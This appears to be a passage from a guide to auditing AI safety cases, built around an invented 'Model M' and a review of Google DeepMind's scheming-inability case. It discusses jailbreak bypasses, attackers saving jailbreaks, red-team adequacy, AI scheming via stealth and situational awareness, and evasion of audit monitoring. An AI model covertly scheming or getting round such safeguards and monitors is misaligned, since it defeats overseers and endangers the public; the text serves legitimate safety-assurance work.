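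The inputs must also describe the same attacker. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as having less than $30,000 and an attempt as more than two weeks' work. Success rates from Model M's novices, who have $500 and 40 hours, would therefore be the wrong inputs for their model.

The baseline can also be wrong. Model M adds less harm if attackers can get the same help from a rival's model. That model may be much easier to bypass, since the cost of finding a bypass varies more than a hundredfold between models, according to the *AI Security Leaderboard*. But if every developer treats its rivals' weak safeguards as part of the baseline, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk grows.

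### Which inputs drive the answer

The auditor can change one input at a time and see at what value the added harm reaches the threshold. The ranges below are invented, like the other values for Model M.

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Added successes a year | Value that reaches 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 300 to 3,000 | 0.03 to 0.30 | 2,000 |
| Success without Model M | 0.1% | 0% to 0.2% | 0.15 to 0.05 | None |
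| Success with the unguarded model | 0.3% | 0.2% to 1% | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.5% |
| Actors who would pay for a bypass | 5% | 1% to 20% | 0.02 to 0.40 | 10% |
| Days without working safeguards | 0 | 0 to 30 | 0.10 to 0.26 | About 19 |

The success rate without Model M can't raise the result above the threshold, so the auditor should spend more time on the other inputs, especially the 5%. Forty hours of jailbreaking would add little work for someone who plans to spend a year on a weapon, so the figure is plausible only if most attackers give up early or a bypass takes much longer.

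### Whether the red team and the patches are good enough

Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers to be more competent on average than novices, with comparable resources and good incentives. In their example, the developer pays contractors a bonus for breaking the safeguards and makes sure that they own no shares in the company. Model M's five contractors had 40 hours each, no more than a single novice has in the restated claim. Even higher average competence may not be enough, because the 5% of attackers who would make the effort to bypass the safeguards may include unusually skilled ones. Shah and colleagues suggest compensating for attackers' greater effort by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

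The auditor can check the patching time by asking for records of past fixes or by running a drill. Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills as practice for the developer. Suppose the specialists report a bypass of Model M on 1 March. The developer blocks the exact wording on 4 March, but simple rewordings work until 24 March. The safeguards were down for 23 days, not three, which would raise the year's added harm to 0.22. In real use, the count should start when attackers could first use the bypass, which may be long before the developer learns of it.

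Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch. For such cases, the auditor should ask who has the authority to restrict access to Model M and whether that person has ever practised doing it.

### Objections to the method

Critics can object that the calculation makes guesses look more precise than they are. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They recommend cautious estimates, while warning that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. This reply works well when a developer uses the model to decide which safeguard to improve, but less well when the developer uses it to claim that 0.10 is safely below 0.2. If attempts, willingness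 to pay and success with the unguarded model were each 30% higher than estimated, the added harm would be about 0.25. The developer should report a range and claim to meet the threshold only if the whole range is below it.

Nobody knows how many attackers there are, since most failed attempts are never discovered. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts to choose a conservative number. An auditor who distrusts that number can still report that, taking the other inputs as given, the safeguards remove 95% of the added harm, because this percentage doesn't depend on the number of attempts. But the percentage alone can't show that the remaining harm is acceptable.

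The number of attempts may also rise if AI makes them easier, although Clymer and colleagues assume it stays fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) accounts for more attacks, more successful attacks and attacks on larger targets, and represents the experts' uncertainty as a distribution. If a published bypass of Model M encouraged 500 more attempts a year, the yearly rate of added harm would be 3.5 instead of 2.0.

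A safety case that covers only one route to harm is seriously limited, because an attacker may choose another. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or close to harmless use, so that someone who can't get help with it probably can't get help with the others. The developer would need evidence for that inference. Clymer and colleagues also concede that the safety case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause great harm.

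The red team's curves measure the effort needed to find a bypass, but an attacker can copy one from a forum with almost no effort. Continued testing, rewards for reported jailbreaks and quick patches are meant to limit how long a copied bypass keeps working. These measures work better against public bypasses than against those that attackers share privately.

Attackers may also save their best methods for later. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who weighs the chance that a jailbreak stops working against the greater value of using it on a future model. If the chance that it still works halves every 12 months and capabilities double every 4.3 months, the attacker does best to wait about 13 months. The post is more about well-funded groups than novices, but a leak from such a group could make Model M's safeguards collapse without warning.

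### Later uses of the approach

No developer appears to have published a completed version of this safety case for a real product. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 has a similar structure. The company expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, so it tries to make one very hard to develop and keeps customer data for 30 days to help investigate attacks. But its statement doesn't estimate how many attackers the difficulty would deter or how much harm would remain.

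*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that anyone can download. Skilled users can remove the safeguards from such models, but the safeguards may still deter some opportunistic misuse. The calculation also subtracts the harm done by hindering defenders, which the uplift model omits. A regulator deciding whether Model M's safeguards are worthwhile would need estimates of both the misuse they deter and the harm they do by hindering defenders.

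## Assessing the safety case

Model M's developer has combined its test results, its estimate of added harm and its plans for patching into a safety case, and the auditor has to judge whether these support the case's conclusion. A safety case applies only to deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so this one doesn't cover a version of Model M sold to laboratories. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. When Anthropic published sketches of AI safety cases, it estimated that a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

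### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is a record, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the top claim above and the evidence at the bottom. Model M's developer has written this one:

- **Top claim:** With every safeguard on, the public chat application adds fewer than 0.2 successes a year at the dangerous biology task.
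- **Claim 1:** Only novices could gain enough from Model M to matter. The evidence is the opinion of three experts.
- **Claim 2:** A bypass takes so much effort that no more than 5% of novices would pay for it. The evidence is 0 harmful answers to 3,000 prompts and no universal jailbreak in 200 hours.
- **Claim 3:** If a bypass becomes public, the developer will restore the safeguards before they have been down for 19 days in a year. The evidence is a written policy on patching.

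The calculation of added harm connects the three claims to the top one, but no argument connects the 200 hours to the 5%. The developer would need to argue that its contractors searched at least as well as real attackers would, and that the effort they spent would deter 95% of those attackers. Such gaps are easy to miss in prose and easier to see when the argument is drawn as a tree.

Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes doubts part of the safety case. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate one of the steps. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, as a published jailbreak would contradict "no jailbreak exists". Others don't contradict the claim but remove the reason for believing it. If Model M's judge is faulty, for example, the model may still be safe, but the zero is no longer evidence of that. The developer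 records each defeater beside the step it threatens, then tries to resolve it by refuting it with evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim.

The method aims at "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. This standard is achievable because only credible doubts count. The auditor can set aside the possibility that all five contractors lied about their hours if there is no sign of it, but has to address a doubt about the judge, whose instructions are in the file.

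### A safety case reviewed from outside

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

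*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim before the work began and could comment on a draft near the end. METR, by contrast, received private documents and written answers for its reviews of Anthropic's reports.

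The reviewers conclude that their method, Assurance 2.0, revealed important concerns. This is weak evidence that it works better than careful reading, because Bloomfield is one of its inventors and no second team reviewed the same case without it. Many of the concerns had already appeared in the first round, when the reviewers read the case separately and noted their doubts. An auditor with two weeks instead of three months could start with that round.

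Google DeepMind's case is an inability argument, meaning that it rests on what the model can't do. Model M's developer concedes that the model could help but argues that safeguards prevent it from doing so. The findings about Gemini therefore don't apply to Model M, although most of the steps do.

### Purpose, scope and duration

An auditor should first ask which decision the safety case supports. Reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case could not tell whether the company had used it to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as exploratory research. The model's public documentation cites the case, but the company's safety framework calls the approach exploratory. The reviewers collected 14 possible purposes for the case, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which may be unfair if it was meant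 as research.

The next step is to compare the scope of the top claim with that of the argument. In the diagram in Google DeepMind's case, the top claim is that the model is unable to cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had aims its developer didn't intend. Most of the text concerns the narrower category of harm through scheming, and the abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". As the reviewers understand it, the company chose the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The reviewers still recommend narrowing the claim or adding arguments that address the other routes to harm it covers.

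Then the auditor looks for a definition of the harm. Google DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the safety case, and elsewhere it left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers considered this unworkable, so they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. This let them continue, but they could no longer be sure they were testing the claim the company meant to make.

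The reviewers had more trouble with the description of the system and its surroundings. Google DeepMind's phrase "internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. It was also unclear whether "the AI model" included its tools, memory and monitoring. The reviewers wrote their own description with 11 components, including the people who assign tasks and those who can stop the system. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model itself.

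Finally, a safety case needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner. Google DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors within four months, but didn't tie this to any measurable condition. The reviewers point out that situational awareness and planning skill make a product more useful, so Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities that its argument required the model to lack. Model M's case has a similar weakness, because each more capable version could give a successful attacker better help.

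### Paths to harm

The auditor should write their own list of ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's threat analysis closely, because people who read the developer's list first tend to think of variations on it. The reviewers brainstormed as a group and then worked out four paths to harm in detail.

One of the paths the reviewers describe involves no scheming. An engineer gives an AI coding assistant too much access, the assistant proposes a change to a live service, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. The service then fails under ordinary load, and the businesses that depend on it lose large sums. This could happen even if Google DeepMind was right that the model lacks both abilities. The reviewers judged the path moderately plausible, but they did not measure its probability.

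The list also helps an auditor decide how much proof to demand. Car makers classify a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people would be exposed to it and how easily someone could control it. The reviewers used these three factors to place Google DeepMind's case in a high category, because the harm was severe by definition, exposure could be wide and control was uncertain. A similar classification for cars or aircraft would require formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and several independent kinds of evidence. The reviewers found that the case, like the field generally, fell short of this.

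### Logic and defeaters

Two reviewers checked the logic by each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. The crucial question was whether severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. If it does, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them. If one ability is sufficient, or if the surroundings can make up for a missing one, the developer has to show that the model lacks both. The reviewers recommended the stricter test, showing that it lacks both. They also found evidence attached directly to claims, with no argument for why it supported them.

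Google DeepMind had already identified at least nine of the defeaters on the reviewers' list. It had acknowledged, for instance, that its comparisons with human performance used few people and gave noisy results. The reviewers praised this openness but criticized the company for neither resolving these defeaters nor explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

They disputed the premise about stealth with two counter-examples in which nobody was hiding anything. Google DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders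 to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is a better counter-example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severity. A defender of the original argument could also reply that both events were accidents, and that a rare accident doesn't show that someone could cause the same damage on purpose. But this reply defends only a narrower premise about deliberate sabotage, and the top claim also covered accidents.

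The reviewers then read the sources cited for the premises. The company had cited two papers as expert consensus for the claim that a model needs basic situational awareness. The reviewers thought these papers supported only a weaker claim, that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. For the claim about human oversight, the evidence was labelled "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph of analogy. An auditor can check cited sources in this way without special access.

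### Weighing the evidence

The reviewers used the reasoning behind a likelihood ratio to weigh each group of Google DeepMind's tests. They considered whether the tasks represented the ability in question, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether the result would carry over to real use.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
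| It lacks such stealth in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the situational awareness that these tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

They reported these categories without numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did the weighing valued it for making them examine the evidence from several angles, but found its outputs "not directly useful". They recommend trying the weighing if time permits. Reading the tests with those three questions in mind would probably give most of the benefit.

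### Counter-cases and residual doubt

A list of 20 defeaters can leave a reader unsure whether any of them matters. A counter-case uses the important ones to argue, with its own claims and evidence, that the safety case doesn't justify the decision. Writing one also makes the auditor look for evidence behind each doubt, and a doubt that sounded serious in a list may turn out to have none.

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases. In one, they argue that the company's tests can't establish that a dangerous ability is absent, partly because the company didn't prove that the model had performed as well as it could. In another, they argue that the company assumed human oversight of AI would be effective without describing in detail how it would work. The third concerns the organisation rather than the product. Even an excellent test result is poor support for a deployment if the developer can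 change the model without testing it again, or if nobody in the company has the authority to stop a release. This counter-case is the easiest to apply to other developers because it doesn't depend on any particular ability.

For each doubt that remains, the developer should estimate the risk, explain why it is acceptable and record who accepted it. The auditor should make an estimate before reading the developer's, because people's estimates tend to move towards a number they have already seen. Google DeepMind expected its case to hold in the near future despite the defeaters it had listed, but didn't estimate the risk they posed. The reviewers therefore treated the case as incomplete and didn't try to assess confidence in its top claim.

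### What the developer should supply

Much of the reviewers' time went into reconstructing things that the developer may already have had. With closer contact, they write, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further. They recommend that developers give reviewers at least the following:

- the structured argument, the decision it supports and the exact system it covers;
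- a description of who will use the system, with which tools and under what oversight;
- a log of hazards with their causes and consequences, and numerical targets for reducing the risk;
- the full design of each test, including how the developer chose its thresholds and why the result should carry over to real use;
- known defeaters, the weakest parts of the argument and the evidence that would overturn it;
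- the changes that would make the case invalid;
- sample logs, including failures and near misses.

When a developer has to keep part of its safety case confidential, the reviewers want it to disclose that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted outsiders under controlled access. They also recommend naming the organisation as the author of the safety case, because a named employee may take criticism personally and the organisation is responsible for the release anyway.

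These requests could create a lot of work for developers. The reviewers also acknowledge that published criticism may discourage companies from sharing their safety cases. Google DeepMind received this detailed list of faults only because it had published its argument. A regulator could remove this disadvantage of publishing by requiring every large developer to submit a case.

### How much confidence the top claim deserves

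A claim can contain a probability, which is separate from how confident an auditor is in the claim. For example, an auditor might be 80% confident that fewer than one novice in 100 will succeed, where the 80% reflects the strength of the argument and evidence rather than how often novices succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that a developer can choose between making a strong claim that deserves little confidence and a weaker claim that deserves more.

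They describe two ways to calculate confidence in a claim that depends on several steps, all of which have to hold:

> product: multiply the confidence in each step
>
> sum of doubts: subtract the confidence in each step from 1, add up the results and subtract the total from 1

Suppose the auditor is 90% confident in Model M's claim 1 and 80% confident in each of claims 2 and 3. If the claims are independent, the auditor should be about 58% confident that all three hold (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they are not, that confidence could be as low as 50%, which is what remains after subtracting the doubts of 10%, 20% and 20%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident in each claim and much less confident in a conclusion that needs all three.

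Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small, seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about future events, and expect a full safety case to be harder still. The result applies to arguments in which every step must hold. A developer might do better by supporting the same claim with several different lines of argument, so that the claim can still hold if one of them fails.

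The product is also correct only if the claims fail independently. If Model M's safety team is understaffed, its red-teaming and its patching may both be poor, so claims 2 and 3 would tend to fail together and the product would be too pessimistic. Depending on how much the doubts overlap, the probability that all three claims hold could be from 50% to 80%.

Treating related evidence for a single claim as independent causes the opposite error and makes the developer's case look stronger than it is. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds on claim 2 and thinks that each of the two clean results, from the prompts and from the red team, is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the results are independent, the odds rise to 25 to 1, or 96%. But if both relied on the same judge, and that judge passes harmful replies, both could be clean even though the model produced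 harmful replies. The second result might then add almost nothing, which would leave the odds near 5 to 1, or 83%, and make the chance that the claim is false more than four times as high.

Two experts may give very different probabilities for the individual steps. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates separately, read each other's reasoning and then revise. An outsider with the same models, instructions and documents could repeat the exercise and read the reasoning behind each number, which is rarely possible with a panel of people.

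This would make the estimates easier to check, but a panel can be consistently wrong. Models trained on similar text may share the same blind spots, so their agreement could be mistaken for agreement among independent experts. It would also be unwise to include Model M in a panel that assesses it. An auditor could use such a panel to find the steps on which estimates differ most, and have people assess those. Barrett and colleagues suggest only that the method deserves more investigation. They also found that trying to quantify confidence could improve a safety case even when the numbers were hard to defend.

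### The case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called a "lamentable job" in the *Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry for the British government. He found it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who produced it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They had treated the work as a matter of documentation. AI developers could easily make the same assumption about a chatbot that millions of people have used without a known disaster.

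Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias can affect honest and competent engineers. She argues that safety analysis should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, early enough to change the design. Engineers who write a safety case after finishing the system mostly defend decisions they have already made.

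Independent review answers part of this criticism. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. A developer's own staff have little reason to write such counter-cases. But reviewers who set out to find faults will find them in any safety case, even one for a safe system, so someone still has to judge which faults matter.

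Outside review can also become a formality. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do the job properly and had supported the work when it should not have. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger. An auditor can test whether a safety case is more than paperwork by asking what the developer changed because of it. If nothing changed, the developer probably wrote it too late or found too little while writing it.

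OpenAI has tried to address the criticism in its own process with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of initial guidelines published on 28 September 2026. The post proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

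Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for assessing the safety case for a training run. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the case. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan for pausing the affected runs.

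The dissenting report is in effect a compulsory counter-case, and it comes early enough to stop the work. But its author is a colleague of the people under review and may hesitate to delay an expensive run. The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November could help, since their work is meant to complement its safety cases. However, under the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo Research, one of these assessors, may publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

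The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or public release. Even so, a safety case for a training run would do little to settle a claim like Model M's, which concerns what the public can get out of the product.

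### Model M's safety case

The auditor now takes Model M's case through the same steps.

| Step | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Purpose and decision | The developer cites the case in support of the public release, but its date is a month after the release |
| Scope | One biology task and one kind of attacker; nothing on the developer's other products |
| Harm | "Success" means completing the task, with no estimate of how many people it could hurt |
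| System and surroundings | A diagram of the classifiers, but no account of how they handle files they can't open |
| Period of validity | None |
| Paths to harm | The auditor lists five, including trained biologists who want to work faster; the case covers one |
| Logic | No argument connects the red team's 200 hours to the 5% of novices who would pay for a bypass |
| Weight of evidence | Weak for claims 1 and 2; almost none for claim 3, since a policy doesn't show that anyone can carry it out |

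This document is dated too late to have informed the decision to release Model M. It could still justify keeping the model on sale, so the auditor asks the developer to restate the document's purpose and add an expiry date.

The counter-case is that a bypass of Model M probably exists, since the AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Once somebody publishes the bypass, a novice can copy it with almost no effort. The developer has never shown that it can close a public bypass within 19 days. The developer's automated judge would also miss most of the resulting harm, because it flags only complete procedures.

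The auditor has collected 17 defeaters and has to decide which to pursue. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much each doubt affects confidence and the logic of the argument, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much effort it would take to settle. Three stand out for Model M.

| Defeater | Step it would break | Evidence that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge passed replies that gave material help | From 0 harmful answers in 3,000 to claim 2 | A screened biologist rescores the archived replies against the confidential list of ten steps and finds none with five or more correct; the 72 prompts whose first replies are lost go through the test again |
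| The red team searched less well than real attackers would | From 200 hours without a universal jailbreak to claim 2 | Several longer campaigns, with full knowledge of the safeguards, that also count narrow bypasses; the same testers first find planted weaknesses in a deliberately weakened copy |
| A published bypass would keep working for too long | From the patching policy to claim 3 | Dated records of past fixes, and an unannounced drill in which the developer blocks a new bypass and its rewordings well within 19 days |

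Checking the judge comes first because the doubt about its scoring is probably justified and a biologist could settle it within weeks. If rescoring finds even a few replies with five correct steps, the developer will have to withdraw its reported result of zero, and there will be little point in debating how well that result supports claim 2. The work on the red team costs the most, and without the planted weaknesses, a second failure to find a bypass would be as hard to interpret as the first.

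Removing all three defeaters would still leave the 5% figure uncertain. Better red-teaming can show how much effort a bypass takes, but nobody can survey would-be weapon makers to find out how many would make that effort. If the true share were 20%, the top of the auditor's plausible range, the added harm would be twice the threshold. The developer can weaken the top claim to "no more than 0.4", which deserves more confidence but may be harder to defend as acceptable. Otherwise, a named executive has to accept in writing that the real figure may exceed the company's limit.

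## Stating the audit's conclusion and how long it holds

In the completed tests of Model M, nobody among the 20 novices or in the comparison group got five of the ten key steps right. The two specialists found no bypass, and the 2,000 innocent conversations produced no harmful answers. This evidence supports a much weaker conclusion than "Model M is safe", which the developer would like the auditor to write, because the tests were small and the developer withheld its most important records. The auditor has to tell readers how much of the conclusion is taken on trust and when they should stop relying on it.

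### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The level doesn't measure how safe the product is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
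| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several model versions, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | The company's statements are true | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access; samples of logs, decision records, interviews across several teams | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
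| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access and continuous monitoring, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independently chosen teams; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody is using an evasion technique unknown to the people who designed the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

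Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Suppose Model M's developer ran a second red-team exercise, got bad results and hid them. At AAL-1, the auditor asks whether there were other tests, and the developer says no. At AAL-2, the auditor reads a sample of the testing logs and finds the exercise only if the sample includes it. At AAL-3, the auditor can read all the logs and the staff's messages about safety, so the developer would have to tamper with the monitoring to hide the exercise. At AAL-4, the auditor checks the monitoring against evidence that the developer can't easily alter, such as hardware that certifies what it has run, and offers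 rewards to employees who report hidden computing. So only AAL-4 can rule out material deception, though a completely new evasion technique might still succeed.

An AAL-2 audit can detect sloppy testing and cherry-picked results, so it may be enough for a customer who worries more about carelessness than fraud.

Model M's auditor spent months on the work but could not switch off the classifiers or test other versions of the model. The audit therefore does not meet AAL-1's requirements for access, and the extra time doesn't make up for that.

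### Forms borrowed from financial auditing

Financial auditors choose among four standard forms of opinion, depending on whether they found an error or lacked evidence and on how much of the accounts the problem affects. The same forms could work for a safety claim.

| Form | When a financial auditor uses it | What could lead to it for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | There is enough evidence, and it reveals no material error | Hundreds of novices fail, a biologist rescores the archive and finds no harmful help, and a patching drill succeeds |
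| Qualified | There is a material error or gap, but it affects only part of the accounts | The same, except that nobody could test one of the supported languages |
| Adverse | Errors are material and affect the accounts as a whole | Six of the 20 novices succeed, and nobody in the comparison group does |
| Disclaimer | So much evidence is missing that the auditor can't form an opinion | The replies are withheld, and the auditor's own tests are too small |

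The last row describes Model M's case, so the auditor issues a disclaimer. An adverse opinion would require evidence that the claim is false, and the auditor has none.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Drawing an adverse inference is different from giving an adverse opinion. Model M's developer had no adequate reason to refuse a supervised reading, so the auditor can fairly give the developer's reported zero no weight. Concluding that the developer is hiding harmful answers would go too far.

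Auditors also distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, they do less work and usually report that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the claim is right, though still without certainty. Brundage and colleagues give a negative statement as their example for AAL-1: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". In their example for AAL-2, the auditor makes a positive statement, confirming that the company followed its release procedure.

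A conclusion of "we found no evidence" is easy to abuse because someone who looked for only ten minutes could truthfully say the same. Auditors should state alongside it how long they looked, what access they had and which methods they used. In a post on third-party evaluations, OpenAI makes the related recommendation that reports specify which claim the test setup was designed to support.

The report's verbs should also make clear how the auditor got each piece of evidence. "The developer told the auditor" describes an interview, "the auditor inspected" describes a document review, and "the auditor tested" describes an experiment. If the report uses "confirmed" for all three, readers can't tell them apart.

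### Model M's conclusion

> The auditor expresses no opinion on whether fewer than one in 100 novices can get material help from Model M with the dangerous biology task, because the evidence is insufficient. Between 3 August and 11 September, 20 novices spent up to 40 hours each on a harmless stand-in task, using the public chat application with every safeguard on. None got five of the ten key steps right, but this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. Two specialists found no bypass in a combined 80 hours. The auditor could not verify the developer's figure of "0 harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts", because the developer withheld the replies and declined a supervised reading. The developer says it set no threshold before its test, and it has not shown how quickly it can close a published bypass. The auditor had less access than an AAL-1 audit usually includes. These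 findings apply to the system on sale during the test and expire on 1 December, or earlier if one of the events in the annex occurs.

The disclaimer comes first because a reader who saw the clean results first might take them as an endorsement. The other qualifications each prevent a particular misreading:

- "Stand-in task" warns that the safeguards may treat the real task differently.
- "Up to 14%" is 14 times the limit in the claim. Nobody in the comparison group succeeded either, so the task may simply have been too hard for anyone to finish in 40 hours. A third group using Model M without safeguards could have settled this, but the developer didn't offer that version.
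- "In 80 hours between them" stops readers from assuming that a more patient attacker would also fail.
- "By its own account" shows that the statement about the threshold comes from an interview.
- "The system on sale during the test" excludes later versions and other products. The daily check questions gave no sign that the safeguards changed in those six weeks.

The results from the innocent conversations go in a separate paragraph. Finding no failures in 2,000 of these conversations puts the failure rate below about 0.15%, if the conversations were independent and the judges recognised every harmful reply.

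The developer will be tempted to advertise only the sentence about the 20 novices. The auditor can prevent this with a contract that requires the developer to quote the whole paragraph or none of it.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can edit

Readers also need to know whether the auditor was free to reach a worse conclusion. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on pleasing the company. They want lead auditors to own no direct equity in the company, staff to wait before moving between auditor and client, and audit firms to avoid relying on one client for much of their revenue. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which may be too strict for a field with only a few possible clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company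 has to pay for the audit.

A revenue limit wouldn't catch every conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is so large that Anthropic is unlikely to provide 10% of its fees, but Accenture still has an obvious commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding such work.

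The right to edit a report can matter as much as the funding. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

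For Model M, the auditor attaches a short statement of interests, disclosing that the developer chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee in advance. The developer saw the draft a week before publication and could correct factual errors and ask for hazardous details to be moved to the confidential annex, but it could not change or block the conclusion. The fee and the choice of auditor are reasons for some scepticism, but disclosing them lets readers take them into account.

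### The terms of METR's pilot

METR was unusually open about the terms of its pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies shared non-public information, METR wrote a private report for each, and each company then approved which of its information METR could disclose. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report one week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

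Two other terms gave the companies considerable protection. A company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of any of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

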